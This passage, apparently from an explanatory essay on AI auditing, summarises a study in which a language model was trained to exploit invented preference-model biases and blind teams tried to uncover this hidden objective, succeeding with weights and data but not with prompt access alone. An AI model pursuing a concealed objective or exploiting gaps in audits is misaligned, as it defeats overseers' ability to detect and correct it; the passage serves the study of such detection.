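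Investigators can do better than a fixed detector because they can follow up whatever looks odd. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit a set of invented biases in preference models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The teams knew nothing about the biases or the training. Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered its hidden objective by searching the data, questioning the model and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not discover the objective.

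The three successful teams had an advantage that developers would usually lack, because part of the training data consisted of documents that described the biases. A team that searched for the right terms could read about them. In ordinary RLHF, the evidence of a bias is spread across thousands of comparisons, none of which describes it.
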